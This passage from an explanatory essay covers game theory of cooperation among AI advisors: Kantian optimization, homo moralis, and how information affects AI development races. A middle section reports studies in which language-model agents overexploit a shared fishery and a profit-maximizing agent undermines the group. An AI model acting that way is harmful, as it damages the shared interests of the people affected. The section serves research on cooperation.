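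No other pair of efforts would make one boat better off without hurting the other. In any unequal pair, the boat that fishes less would gain if the other cut back to match it. But equal efforts never earn each boat more than 112.5, so the boat that fishes less must earn less than that. At efforts of 5 and 10, for example, the boats earn 75 and 150. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) restate Roemer's general version of this result. It covers symmetric games in which more effort by any player always lowers the others' payoffs, or always raises them, and it compares only non-random choices.

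The rule puts A at a disadvantage if only A follows it. B's best response to A's 7.5 is 11.25, which earns B 126.6 and leaves A with 84.4.

| | B follows the Kantian rule | B plays its best response |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the Kantian rule** | A gets 112.5, B gets 112.5 | A gets 84.4, B gets 126.6 |
| **A plays its best response** | A gets 126.6, B gets 84.4 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

The choice of rule is therefore a prisoner's dilemma too. Kantian advice leaves A about 14 worse off if B follows the rule and about 16 worse off if B does not. This is the central objection to giving such advice to one principal.

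### Boats with different costs

Suppose that effort also lowers each player's payoff, by ½*a*² for A's effort of *a* and by *b*² for B's effort of *b*. A wants both boats to put in 6, and B wants both to put in 5, so they have no simple Kantian equilibrium.

In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) handles such cases by considering proportional changes in effort. A set of efforts is a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium* if no player would prefer that everyone multiply their effort by the same factor. In a fishing commons, the equilibrium is efficient if every boat puts in some effort and receives a share of the catch equal to its share of the total effort.

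To see why, let *F*(*X*) be the total catch from a total effort of *X*, and let *c*(*a*) be A's cost. A earns (*a*/*X*)*F*(*X*) − *c*(*a*). If everyone scales their effort up slightly, A's share *a*/*X* stays the same, and A's payoff changes in proportion to

*a*[*F*′(*X*) − *c*′(*a*)].

A wants no change when an extra hour adds as much to the total catch as it costs A. Efficiency requires the same condition. A boat playing its best response fishes past this point, because it ignores what its extra hour takes from the other boat's catch.

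The efficient efforts here are 7.5 for A and 3.75 for B, which earn them 112.5 and 56.25. If each instead chose a best response to the other, A would put in about 8.2 and earn 100.4, while B would put in about 5.5 and earn 59.5. The Kantian rule raises their total from about 160 to 169, but B is worse off than if neither boat followed it.

Roemer (2015), in *Kantian optimization*, argues that Kantian equilibria dominate Nash equilibria in simple models where actions have harmful or beneficial side effects. Grillo (2026) objects that Kantian equilibria do not always leave everyone better off when players differ. Grillo considers this an important limitation because cooperation is supposed to benefit everyone who takes part, and proposes that acting "alike" should instead mean gaining equally over the Nash equilibrium. If the boats could make side payments, A would have to pay B about 7.7 to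 equalize their gains.

The rule also allows more than one outcome. Without the extra costs, any two efforts that add up to 15 are a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, including unequal efforts such as 5 and 10. No fishing at all is also an equilibrium, because zero times any factor is still zero.

The right meaning of "the same change" also depends on how the players share what they produce. If the boats pooled their catch and split it equally, the efficient version would test whether each wanted everyone to *add* the same number of hours. Roemer (2018) calls proportional and equal division the two classical rules of cooperative distribution, and sees their link with Kantian optimization as support for that approach. A critic could reply that this means choosing the description of the action to fit the desired result. Two advisors could both follow Kant and still give incompatible advice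 because they described the action differently.

### Belief, morality or rationality

Philosophers and economists also disagree about what kind of rule Kantian optimization is. It might be a prediction about what the other player will do. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as it would want them all to choose. He called this *superrationality*. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that the premise can be true for AI agents, because two agents can run the same code. But if B's advisor reports best responses, A's advisor cannot truthfully tell A that B will do whatever A does.

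The rule might instead describe what people value. *Kantian Categorical Imperative and Dynamic Games of Common-Property Resource Exploitation* models players whose preferences include moral scruples, and finds that a Nash equilibrium among them can keep the use of a renewable commons efficient at every moment. This is consistent with loyal advice, because the payoffs the advisor works with already include those scruples.

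Roemer argues that cooperators have ordinary preferences but optimize differently. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2019), he writes that Nash optimizers treat the other players as part of the environment, while Kantian optimizers treat them as part of the action. He insists that Kantian optimization is "not irrational" and that cooperation does not need altruism. In *How We Cooperate* (2019), he ties the rule to solidarity and trust. People follow it when they see that they face the same situation and expect the others to follow it too.

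Trust does not fully answer the objection, though. Even if A is certain that B will put in an effort of 7.5, A earns 126.6 by putting in 11.25 and only 112.5 by matching B. To match B, someone with ordinary preferences would have to give up a certain gain of about 14.

Roemer (2012), in *Kantian Optimization, Social Ethos, and Pareto Efficiency*, replies to the charge that Kantian behaviour is utopian by saying there is some evidence, perhaps much, that people do behave this way. He adds that if cultures evolve through competition between groups, the efficiency of Kantian behaviour could have helped it spread. That may explain why many people behave this way, but it gives a single firm no reason to adopt the rule against a rival that doesn't follow it.

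### Homo moralis

People need not be wholly selfish or wholly Kantian. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study people who mix the two. Let π(*x*, *y*) be a player's payoff from choosing *x* against a rival that chooses *y*. *Homo moralis* then maximizes

(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*),

where κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 this is ordinary self-interest, and at κ = 1 it is the simple Kantian rule. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives the version for many players, in which each of the others independently switches to one's own strategy with probability κ. The switching is hypothetical, so nobody has to believe that it will happen.

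If firm B restrains, a *homo moralis* at firm A values restraint at 100 and defection at 112(1 − κ) + 72κ. Restraint is at least as good as defection if κ is 0.30 or more, which is also the discount factor needed for the grim trigger in the repeated game. If B defects, a κ of about 0.22 is enough to make restraint at least as good. A principal with a κ above 0.30 is therefore no longer in a dilemma, and its loyal advisor will recommend restraint whatever B does.

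In the fishery without extra costs, two boats with the same κ each put in 30/(3 + κ). At κ = 0.5 this is about 8.6, and each earns 110. If a half-moral boat (κ = 0.5) is paired with a purely selfish one, it earns 89 and the selfish boat earns 119.

If morality costs money, evolution might be expected to remove it. Alger and Weibull show that it can survive if similar people tend to meet each other, even when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Suppose everyone in a large population of boats puts in 10, and a few newcomers put in less. If they met other boats at random, they would nearly always face 10 and earn less than 100. But if half of each newcomer's encounters were with others of its kind, perhaps because children learn their habits from neighbours they later fish with, an effort of *x* would earn

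½*x*(30 − 2*x*) + ½*x*(20 − *x*).

The best effort is then about 8.3. Newcomers who choose it earn 104 while the established boats earn 100, so the newcomers spread. A *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5 would maximize the same expression. In general, Alger and Weibull find that the stable κ equals the *index of assortativity*, which measures how much more likely people of a given kind are to meet that kind than other people are.

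A similar process might select among AI advisors if users switch to whichever advisor earns its users the most. A Kantian advisor would then need its users to deal mainly with one another, because popularity alone would not protect it. If 60% of firms used it and met rivals at random, its users would often face each other, but other firms would face them just as often and exploit them.

### Universalization tests on language models

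Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested something close to the Kantian question on language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one scenario the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Five agents can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake.

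Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tried exhausted their resources quickly, and the best, GPT-4o, lasted all twelve months in only 53% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before next month's stock would fall. With this *universalization* prompt, the agents lasted four months longer on average and harvested 29 more units each.

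Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*", repeated the fishery test with some newer models, using only a few runs of each:

| Model | Months survived without the prompt | Months survived with it | Tons per agent without it | Tons per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
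| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

The prompt probably helped mainly by correcting the models' mistakes about consequences, which an ordinary loyal advisor would also do. It included the sustainable catch, and even a selfish agent gains from keeping the lake alive, since 10 tons a month for a year is worth far more than 20 tons once. GPT-4o had been fishing too little and caught more after reading the prompt. These results therefore do not show that the models became more moral.

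Piatti and colleagues also took groups of four GPT-4o agents without the prompt and added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest nearly halved. But in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to train the preference itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player could see the first player's move, with worked solutions for a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. They made a self-interested version in the same way. They then estimated κ from the models' choices in this game and two others. The estimate was 0.05 for the original model and 0.41 for the moral model, compared with 0.10 for people in an earlier experiment.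 It was 0.17 for the self-interested model, although its training examples assumed zero.

The moral model restrained 98% of the time when it moved first, 89% of the time after its partner had restrained, and only 6% of the time after its partner had defected. This fits the theory, because if everyone restrained first and then copied their partner, they would gain as much as if everyone restrained unconditionally. The Kantian part of the formula therefore scores the two policies equally, while the selfish part gives a higher score to copying, which punishes defectors. A Kantian advisor is thus much less exposed to exploitation if it can see the rival's move, or if it uses the conditional programs of the previous section.

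In one version of the game, T + S was 100 and 2R was only 90. Players were equally likely to move first or second, so a rule of restraining when moving first and defecting when moving second would have earned everyone 50 on average, compared with 45 from mutual restraint. In that version, the moral model restrained after its partner's restraint only 32% of the time, which is consistent with Roemer's point about the rewards to cooperation.

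The training carried over less well to a pricing contest between two sellers. The equilibrium price was 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. Two sellers with κ = 0.5 should charge about 1.71 in a single round, because each would like both to charge more. But the moral models often charged slightly less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition, and they charged less than the other models even when it encouraged high prices. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that moral preferences may reduce collusion. The formula implies that they should raise prices, so the models may have learned a general idea of fairness to customers instead. There were only three runs of each pairing, so any explanation is tentative.

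*Kant-Q* builds the rule into the learning process instead. Its agents keep a running estimate of each action's value and update it only when they all happen to choose the same action. In a prisoner's dilemma, they learn the values of mutual cooperation and mutual defection but never the value of defecting alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and that up to 200 of them sustained the GovSim fishery with equal catches. That many agents must coordinate their random experiments, because otherwise their actions would almost never match. The researchers acknowledge that the method is "vulnerable to defection".

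### When a principal would choose a Kantian advisor

A Kantian advisor considers only its own principal's payoff, so it is not working for the rival. It also has no need to lie, as long as it explains its rule. But it calculates that payoff as if everyone would copy the principal, even when it knows they won't. In the fishery, A would do better to ignore the advice whatever B does, so the advisor is not loyal if loyalty means aiming only at what the principal will actually get.

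A's owners might still want one if a single decision settled the advice that both firms receive. Suppose one vendor supplies both firms and lets A's owners choose the rule for a shared system, though B may not use it. If B would otherwise defect, A should choose the Kantian rule as long as there is at least a 22% chance that B will follow the system too. If B would otherwise restrain, the chance has to be at least 30%. These are the same figures as the thresholds for κ, but here they are real probabilities, and a loyal advisor would recommend the Kantian system to a completely selfish owner. (The owner would like it even better if the vendor gave B the Kantian system and made an exception for A.)

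A selfish principal may also gain from a partly Kantian agent if rivals can see its κ and tend to match what it does. In the earlier example of two price-setting firms, A earned 104 instead of 100 by appointing a gentler manager. An agent with a κ of 0.375 would charge the same price as that manager, but a fully Kantian agent would charge so much that A sold nothing. In the fishery, where B responds to A's restraint by fishing more, any visible κ above zero costs A money.

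In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) examine who would choose an AI that cannot defect. Some people in their model are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get a large enough bonus from mutual restraint to prefer it to exploiting a partner. People can see which AI their partner uses, but not their partner's type.

With the two firms' payoffs and a bonus of 20, conditional cooperators without access to the moral AI restrain only if they make up at least half the population. When the AI is available, some of them will adopt it once they make up about 14%, because other cooperators who see it in use know that restraint is safe. If conditional cooperators make up 30%, about 18% of the whole population uses the AI.

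Selfish people also see it and defect. Excluding the bonus, users of the moral AI earn about 75 on average and selfish people earn about 79. If people copy whoever earns more, conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody wants the moral AI.

Ao and Wu find that this need not happen if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, adopts the moral AI, because that is the only way to find a partner. Even an advisor loyal to a selfish principal would recommend it. Competing firms and rival states usually cannot refuse to deal with each other, since a firm that ignores its competitor still loses customers to it.

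## Whether accurate information slows a race or speeds it up

In a stag hunt or a repeated game, the best choice depends on facts that a player may not know, such as how dangerous a technology is, how far a rival has progressed and what the rival is doing now. A loyal advisor supplies those facts. People disagree about whether truthful advice would calm an AI race or make it worse, mainly because they disagree about what happens once both rivals have this information.

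Free and accurate information cannot hurt someone who acts alone, at least on average, because they can always ignore it. This argument fails in a game because information can also change what the other players do.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, asked how much a community should pay an outsider who could tell all its members the future at once. His answer was "NONE", as quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus* (2009). The news can even do harm. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 200, but one crop survives only a wet summer and the other only a dry one. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split whatever survives, so that each is sure of 100. If a reliable forecast reaches them both before they sign, the farmer whose crop will survive has no reason to share, and both have lost their insurance.

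Still Titled objects that Hirshleifer's answer defies common sense and experience. His answer depends on the farmers having no other use for the forecast. If they still had time to switch crops, the forecast would raise the total harvest. In business competition, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) found that public information has a positive value in some kinds of two-firm industry and a negative value in others.

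### A pause that depends on ignorance

In the earlier example of two AI developers, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either 5% or 20%, regardless of how many developers build, and both developers think the two figures are equally likely. Until they learn more, they can only act on the average, 12.5%.

| What both developers know | Both restrain | Builds alone | Restrains alone | Both build | Game |
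|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The risk is 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| Only the average, 12.5% | 0 | −2.5 | −20 | −11.25 | Stag hunt |

Developers who don't know the real risk can sustain a pause, because one that built alone would expect −2.5 instead of 0. If truthful advisors tell both developers the risk, they race when it is 5% and get −4.5 each, but can still pause when it is 20% and get 0. This leaves both worse off, with an average payoff of −2.25 instead of 0, and raises the overall chance of catastrophe from zero to 2.5%.

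A developer with no rival would have gained from the same news. It would build if the figure were 5%, for a payoff of 5, and hold back if it were 20%, so its average payoff would be 2.5 instead of 0.

Each developer would still like to know the risk. If only A learns it and B keeps restraining, A builds in the 5% case and averages 2.5, while B averages −7. Even if B realizes that A knows, B would not gain by building, because B would then average −7.25 as long as A still restrained in the 20% case.

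| | B does not know the risk | B knows the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not know the risk** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −7, B gets 2.5 |
| **A knows the risk** | A gets 2.5, B gets −7 | A gets −2.25, B gets −2.25 |

Deciding whether to investigate the risk is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer's loyal advisor should investigate the risk and report it, although both developers would be better off if neither advisor could.

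Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, because the rivals also know that one player has become better informed. He showed that if both situations are part of one larger game and only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. The developers are worse off because they both learn the risk.

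### When the truth about risk helps

Not knowing the true risk protects the two developers only if they were pausing. When they know only that the risk averages 12.5%, A must be at least 78% sure that B will pause before it makes sense for A to pause. Without that confidence they race, with an expected payoff of −11.25 each. Learning the true risk could then raise their average payoff to −2.25, partly because A needs to be only 44% sure that B will pause when the risk is known to be 20%.

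False confidence is worse than ignorance. The developers in the earlier example who believed a 20% risk was only 5% expect a payoff of −4.5 from racing but get −18. A pause is possible for them only if they learn the true risk.

The effect also depends on what the developers believed beforehand. Announcing the true risk ended a pause in the earlier example, but it can also make one possible. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of 10%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 13%. Developers who don't know which it is act on the average of 9%, so they race, with an expected payoff of −8.1 each. If they learn the true risk, they race only when it is 5% and can pause when it is 13%, which raises the expected payoff to −2.25.

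A real improvement in safety can have the same effect as good news about risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to limit their dangers, calls this risk compensation. It finds that when competitors are holding back the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer will achieve less than expected or even backfire. In the developers' game, a discovery that cut a known risk from 20% to 5% could turn a pause into a race and raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%.

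*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information cannot hurt anyone. In these games, once players have the information, one feasible set of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other. The paper proves that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for any player. The developers' game meets the condition if the risk is certain to be 20%, because neither developer can do better than 0. It fails if the risk may be 5%, because each developer would then most like to build alone. The condition is also close to necessary. The paper shows that if players disagree about which feasible outcome is best, there is some game with the same feasible payoffs in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

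### Learning who is ahead

Developers may agree about the danger and still not know how capable they or their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this ignorance. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

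The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures the teams' "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

The teams' choice of safety, *s*, depends on what they know:

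- If no team knows any capability, even its own, a small cut in safety of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams choose full safety if μ is at least *en*.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
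- If everyone knows every capability, the leader always wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would rather let the leader win, for (1 − *e*)*s*, as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
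|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. If teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's capabilities, the danger comes from a close race. Both dangers become rarer as μ rises, but at high values the chance of disaster falls in proportion to 1/μ<sup>*n*</sup> when capabilities are private and only 1/μ when they are public. However, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity and μ is low, as in the fourth row.

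The teams themselves do worse when they know more. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if neither knows either team's capability, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.29 if both know both.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in 2013 were nearly ignorant of their own capability. Teams knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers who can now measure their own systems' progress have lost much of that ignorance. Two loyal advisors would remove the rest, since each knows its own principal's position and tries to find out the rival's.

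An agreement can still hold after the players gain this information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose μ and enmity are both 1, and two firms pledge half their winnings to causes they value half as much as their own profits. Losing now matters less, so the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 52%.

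Such a pledge partly insures firms against losing. The farmers' insurance deal collapsed once they knew who would need it, but the leading firm usually still wants the pledge after both firms' capabilities become public, because the pledge makes its own victory safer. With these figures, the leader would want to withdraw only if its lead were above 0.75, which happens in about 6% of races. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to back out after learning each other's capabilities.

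### When the leader may not win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer doesn't always win. If A's performance exceeds B's by *d*, A wins with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>),

where *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. With a lead of 0.5, A wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

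Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get in front. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. As *m* falls, luck plays a larger part and close rivals gain less from cutting corners, so they quickly raise their safety. Under private knowledge, weak states keep taking risks because they suspect that they are behind. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

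The same disclosure might therefore help early in a race and do harm later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that the project would succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this growing confidence as a rise in decisiveness, and argue that speed then took priority over safety.

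They also match their four combinations of information and capability gap to history:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons set off no wider race | The United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build long-range missiles |
| **Public information** | Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States sped up its satellite programme | Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty saw no point in racing |

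The missile case does not clearly show that accurate information slows a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. If the false belief had been driving the race, the correction should have slowed it. Yet the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after the correction. The governments may have had other motives, or programmes may be hard to stop once they have funding.

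The Manhattan Project raises the same doubt. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war.

Public knowledge of a gap can also make a bargain possible. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader shares some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. The leader gains from this only if its lead is large enough, so a loyal advisor would need an accurate estimate of the gap before recommending it.

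### Seeing a rival stop

Information about a rival's conduct lets each side respond to the other's restraint, which information about its capability cannot do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, unlike in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms could speed up again. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

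If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends between a floor and a ceiling in every equilibrium. The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The ceiling is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. In both cases, the firm stops when the disaster rate reaches the proportional growth in profit from continuing.

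One of their examples is a contest for shares of a growing prize. Each firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3, and its share rises as it pulls ahead. The disaster rate after a time *t* is 0.2e<sup>0.4*t*</sup>. For firms that are level, competition for share adds 0.5 to the growth in profit, so the ceiling satisfies

0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2e<sup>0.4*t*</sup>,

which gives a *t* of about 3.5. For a firm whose rival is still at zero, the gain from share is 1/(e<sup>*t*</sup> + 1), so the floor satisfies

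0.3 + 1/(e<sup>*t*</sup> + 1) = 0.2e<sup>0.4*t*</sup>,

which gives about 1.9.

These bounds are far from safe. With those disaster rates, the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 44% at the floor and 78% at the ceiling. Perfect information about conduct makes the race end, but in an equilibrium where one firm is expected to stop first, competition still drives both firms in this example to the ceiling. If their shares had been fixed, they would have stopped at about 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

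The ceiling holds because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. A delay weakens that assurance, because the rival keeps advancing until it learns that the firm has stopped. That progress puts the firm behind and prolongs the danger.

In another example, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if either firm keeps going. At the start of the race, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2. If the news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping together remains one too. That delay is long compared with the race, which would probably be over after one or two units, because stopping together is worth so much more that a firm may gain by stopping even if its rival has only about a 5% chance of noticing in time.

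With faster news, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium of this example. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may wait for each other to stop, but a shorter news delay shortens the expected wait.

### Why more transparency can prevent a pause

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each sees some chance that the other is a "crazy" type that never stops. Here *trust* means the probability a firm puts on its rival being rational. The payoffs of the last example give these thresholds:

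| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Every equilibrium is an endless race | Stopping together and racing are both equilibria | Stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | Trust below 7% | Trust of 7% to 30% | Trust above 30% |
| 2 units | Trust below 9% | Trust of 9% to 17% | Trust above 17% |
| 1 unit | Trust below 11% | Never | Trust above 11% |
| 0.5 units | Trust below 7.9% | Never | Trust above 7.9% |

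Suppose trust is 8%. With a delay of four units, two rational firms can agree to stop at once, although they might also race. Cutting the delay to two units rules out that agreement and leaves only an endless race. A delay of one unit is no better. The delay must fall to about half a unit before a firm benefits from stopping first.

Faster news can keep both firms racing because it shortens the wait for proof that a rival has stopped. A firm that has agreed to stop could keep going until it gets that proof. If news is slow, waiting exposes the firm to a long period of needless danger, so it may as well stop as agreed. If news is faster, each firm prefers to wait for the other, so neither stops. If news is very fast, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

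Even above the upper threshold, rational firms may not always stop. The chance that two of them race forever is at most the square of the ratio between the threshold odds and the odds a firm gives that its rival is rational. If the firm's odds are twice the threshold, the chance is at most 25%.

The low trust figures reflect the example's payoffs, in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, and are not estimates for AI companies. But the pattern suggests that modest improvements in monitoring could make things worse. An inspection scheme that reports every few months might undo an informal understanding but report too infrequently to replace it.

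### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

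The experimenters set the maximum risk, which a player reached by always choosing Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of their two preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

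The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that excluded people's first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being ahead did not reduce Unsafe play. The analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm these patterns.

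The results fit the idea that information about conduct has a strong effect. If people copy what they see, showing them a cautious rival should slow the race and showing them a reckless one should speed it up. But the experiment did not compare people who could see their rival with people who could not, so it doesn't show whether visibility raises or lowers risk overall. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in the race models hurts everyone.

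### Risk, capability and conduct

Whether the truth slows a race depends largely on what it is about:

| The information is about | It tends to slow a race if | It tends to speed up a race if |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Developers had underestimated the danger, and each trusts the other enough to pause | The technology is safer than they had feared |
| **Capability** | It reveals a wide gap | It reveals a close race in which a small lead would be decisive |
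| **A rival's conduct** | It shows restraint, or arrives fast enough for each side to answer the other | It shows a rival racing, or arrives just fast enough to make waiting for proof attractive |

News of greater danger can also speed up a race if stopping would not remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that remains after firms stop. A firm then compares two figures: the rate at which its profit would grow if it advanced, and the growth of the risk divided by the sum of its discount rate and the current level of risk. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, and the disaster rate is 0.2 and rising by 0.08 per unit of time. The second figure is 0.27, so a firm whose profit would grow at a rate of 0.2 should stop. If it learns of a further constant risk of 0.3, the second figure falls to 0.13 and the firm should continue, because it has less expected future profit to protect.

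A single report can contain several kinds of information. An inspector who confirms that a company has paused may also learn how good its unreleased system is, and a test that shows a system is dangerous may also show rivals what it can do. If the race is close and decisive, the safest report would confirm the pause and reveal nothing about capability. Like the mediator with its urn of tickets, the inspector would have to keep the rest from the loyal advisors on both sides. But secrecy can interfere with building trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, and in *Racing to Ruin* firms with too little trust never stop.

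## Whether one player's restraint matters among many

Most of the games so far have had two players, and each player's choice affected the other. But a decision to hand work over to AI may be one of thousands. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that cooperation gets harder as numbers grow, concluding that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" (quoted in Nöldeke and Peña, *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, 2020).

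Suppose four players can pay into a common fund, and every unit paid in returns 0.4 to each of them. A player who gives a unit gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6, but the group as a whole gets 1.6 back and gains 0.6. If each player starts with 20 units, they end up with 32 each when everyone gives everything and 20 each when nobody gives. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything ends up with 44.

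A player loses 0.6 on each unit they give, whatever the others do, so a loyal advisor recommends giving nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

The effect of a larger group depends on whether the return to each player or the total return stays fixed. If each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of 100 players, the giver still loses 0.6, but the group now has a net gain of 39. If the total return stays at 1.6 and 100 players share it, the giver gets back only 0.016 and loses 0.984. Olson's argument fits the second case better.

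### When a minimum number must contribute

Some common goods are provided in full or not at all. Suppose five firms rely on a college that trains people to check the work of AI agents. The college stays open only if at least three firms pay 2 each to support it. If it stays open, each of the five firms gains 10, because any of them can hire its graduates.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed games in which all *N* players receive a benefit *B* if at least *k* of them contribute *c* each. In the basic version, contributors do not get their money back if fewer than *k* players contribute. Contributing counts as restraint here, and withholding as defection.

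| Other firms that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
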